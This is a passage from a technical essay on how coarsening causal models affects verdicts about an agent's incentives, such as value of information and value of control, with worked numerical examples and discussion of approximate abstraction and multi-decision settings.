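Their experiments suggest that such maps can be found in practice. In one task, a model had to work out from a sentence about two people which of them received something. The proposed algorithm has an inner variable for the order in which the names appear. Success was measured by how often the network's output matched the algorithm's after both had received an inner value from another input. With a flexible non-linear map, the match was perfect even for untrained language models with random weights. The algorithm could also be aligned with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million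 parameters that had failed to learn the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, had completed its training.

The result has limits. In a different task, one algorithm stayed at about 50% under every kind of map. The researchers attribute this to the maps being too small. The theorem also proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. But the accuracy figures come from held-out test examples, so testing on new examples did not reveal a problem with the maps for untrained models.

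Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the theorem. Sutter and colleagues see no principled reason for this restriction, since networks may encode some information non-linearly, and they call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. For incentives, the modeller has to fix what X measures before calculating the verdict, by a rule that doesn't refer to the decision or the payment. Such a rule could define X as the colour printed on the ticket, but not as whether that colour differs from the lever's position.

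Lorenz and Tull give a partial formal version of this restriction. In their distributed abstraction, the modeller recodes the fine model before grouping its variables. The recoding must leave the model without cycles and treat inputs separately from other variables. If the decision is an input, the modeller can't combine it with the ticket's colour. The separation helps less in a neural network, because a layer that retains the whole input also contains the decision, and a map of that layer can still mix the decision into the ticket.

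### Models that agree only roughly

Few coarse models are exact, so a useful result must also bound how much an incentive can change when two models nearly agree. If the best average utilities with and without X each change by at most e, the value of information changes by at most 2e, so any value above 2e stays positive. For example, with e = 0.05, a value of information of 0.5 stays between 0.4 and 0.6.

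A verdict of exactly zero has no such protection. Suppose an agent can take a safe payment of 0.5 or guess a hidden fair coin, and a correct guess also pays 0.5. The coarse model gets both amounts wrong by 0.05:

| Model | Safe payment | Correct guess | Best average, coin hidden | Best average, coin seen | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

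Here the value of information changes by the full 2e, so the bound can't be improved in general. If a coarse model gives a value of zero, we can conclude only that the true value is at most 2e.

The hard part is finding e, because the bound in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* covers only each action's average reward, and errors can add up when an agent chooses actions based on what it observes. Suppose a coarse model keeps the earlier treatments 1 and 2, which cure opposite halves of the patients, but understates each treatment's cure rate by 0.1 for the patients it can help. Each treatment's average over all patients is then off by only 0.05, but the policy that gives each patient the right treatment is off by 0.1. With m possible decisions, a policy's error can be m times the largest error from making the same decision for everyone.

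Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define errors that can supply a value for e. They use a distance between states to compare the result of intervening and then coarsening with the result of coarsening and then intervening. In the strictest version, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α if the two results differ by at most α for every allowed intervention in every background state. A looser version averages the difference over background states but still takes the worst intervention. In their El Niño example, the coarse model relates a summary of Pacific winds to a summary of sea temperatures.

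The strict version bounds the change in value of information. Suppose the coarse model keeps D, O and X exactly, allows every forced decision, and gets the utility right to within α in every background state. If the background states also have matching probabilities, every policy's average utility is right to within α, so value of information changes by at most 2α. Under the averaged version, the bound is 2mα, for the reason the treatment example shows.

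Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the modeller, who may give no weight to features that don't interest them. A distance used to judge incentives must count errors in the observations as well as in the utility, or it will leave out losses like the one from merging treatments 1 and 2.

Value of control raises a further problem because a coarse intervention may correspond to several fine ones. Beckers and colleagues suggest weighting these by how likely each is. Someone who sets a room to 70°F, for instance, is unlikely to do it by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. But an agent that controls a variable can choose the method that suits it. If one method in a hundred yields a utility of 1 and the others yield 0, a coarse model that always records 0 has an average error of 0.01 when all methods are equally likely, but an agent that can pick the method gains 1.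 Bounds on value of control therefore have to allow for the coarse model's largest error across the fine interventions, rather than its average error.

An instrumental control incentive can also jump because of a small error in the coarse model, since it depends on which policies are optimal. Suppose decision a yields a utility of 1 entirely through X, and decision b yields 1 directly. Under a, replacing X with the value it would have had under b lowers utility by 1. Under b, the corresponding replacement has no effect. Both decisions are optimal, so there is no incentive on X. If the coarse model overstates a's utility by 0.01, only a is optimal, and the same replacement now lowers utility by 1.01. To exclude such jumps, the best decision after each observation must beat the next best by more than twice the error, much as in the condition for bandits.

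The three-copy example combines approximation with splitting if each copy independently differs from D in 1% of cases. Replacing one copy with its value under D = 0 then lowers the average utility by about 0.019, so each copy has a small but nonzero incentive. Replacing all three lowers it by about 0.999. Forcing one copy to the wrong value also changes the majority in about 2% of background states, so a model with a single X is only an approximate abstraction of this system.

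Coarsening can enlarge errors made before it. Beckers and colleagues prove that if an exact abstraction is followed by an approximation, the total error is no larger than the approximation's. In the reverse order, the error may be k times as large, where k measures how much τ enlarges the differences between the fine models. In an election with 99 voters, predicting 49 votes in favour instead of 50 is an error of 1/99 in the share of votes. Coarsening to the winner turns this into an error of 1, so k = 99.

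### Two tools from 2026

Lorenz and Tull's framework is well suited to stating a general theorem. It defines an abstraction relative to a list of *queries*, the questions a user wants the model to answer, such as what happens after an intervention on some set of variables. The table of averages gives such a list for each incentive, with questions about interventions for the first two and about counterfactuals for the third. The framework also allows inputs whose values aren't set by a function in the model, which suits a decision before the agent has chosen a policy. It doesn't supply the policy's link to the observations or the maximum over policies that defines an incentive.

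They also introduce a stricter relation than ordinary constructive abstraction. In a *mechanism-level* abstraction, each coarse function corresponds to a definite arrangement of fine functions, not just to the same results under intervention. They prove that a constructive abstraction is mechanism-level if its groups of fine variables pass a test on the fine graph. For each coarse variable, one lists the fine variables that can reach its group without passing through the groups of its parents. In their main version for models with randomness, no fine variable may appear on more than one list.

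This test catches one of the earlier errors. If a modeller drops the school's quality but keeps its code and its students' grades, quality appears on both lists and the coarse model fails the test. But passing the test doesn't guarantee that the verdict on value of control stays the same. Merging the website and leaflet passes, since their only outside input remains in the coarse model, yet it creates value of control. A theorem about value of control therefore needs a separate condition on which new functions the agent may choose.

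Neither Lorenz and Tull nor the earlier definitions of abstraction explain how a utility function should change when a model gains or loses variables. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, addresses this. The value of x given y is the extra value it adds, u(x, y) − u(y). Vassend's condition is that once we know a variable's direct effects, the extra value it adds no longer depends on anything other than its causes. Total utility then splits into one local term for each variable and its direct effects:

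u(all variables) = sum over variables X of u(X | direct effects of X)

For an incentive verdict to be independent of granularity, the model must have *value sufficiency*, which means it includes every shared effect of any two of its variables, just as a causal model is usually required to include every shared cause. One of Vassend's examples is orange juice and a medicine that together cause a nasty side effect. To add numbers, suppose the juice is worth 1, the side effect is worth −5 and half of all people take the medicine. Someone who doesn't know whether they have taken it should refuse the juice, since drinking it is worth 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 on average. Someone who knows can drink the juice only if they haven't taken the medicine and gain 0.5 on average, so the information is worth 0.5. If a modeller drops the side effect and leaves the other values unchanged, the juice always seems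 to be worth 1 and the information seems worthless.

In Vassend's framework, adding the side effect back requires a new local term for it and revised terms for its direct causes, the juice and the medicine. All other terms stay the same. A theorem for coarse models that drop variables would need this kind of rule, because the rule identifies where the utility has to change.

Vassend's condition covers only part of the problem. Vassend deals with changes to a causal graph, such as adding a variable or intervening on one, and does not discuss merging variables or blurring their values. The condition is also a proposal about how a rational agent should often value things. A program's reward function may violate the condition, in which case the program's incentives depend on the reward it actually receives.

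### Several decisions

Everitt and colleagues' incentive results assume a single decision, which they consider adequate for supervised learning, bandits and choosing a whole policy in a Markov decision process. They also mention Lee and Bareinboim's (2020) criterion for useful observations when there are several decisions, but that criterion applies to a given graph and does not relate a fine graph to a coarse one.

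With several decisions, a modeller can merge the decisions themselves. Suppose an agent bets on a fair coin once before the toss and once after seeing the result, and each correct bet pays 1. The highest expected total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If a coarse model treats the two bets as one decision, that decision either observes the coin, which gives 2, or doesn't, which gives 1, and neither is correct. The merged model also puts the value of seeing the coin at 1, while the real agent would gain only 0.5 from seeing it before the first bet as well. A theorem would need to account for what the agent knows at each decision, just as the single-decision result accounts for each variable's inputs.

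Everitt and colleagues note that fixing the later policies in advance turns a problem with several decisions into one with a single decision. The verdict then depends on which policies the modeller fixes. Suppose the agent first decides whether to switch on a display that shows a hidden coin, and later guesses the coin. The agent has a control incentive on what the display shows if the later policy follows the display, but not if it always guesses heads. Two models must therefore have the same later policy to yield the same verdict on the earlier incentive. When two later policies are nearly tied, a small error can make the models differ on the later policy, even if the first decision has a clear best choice.
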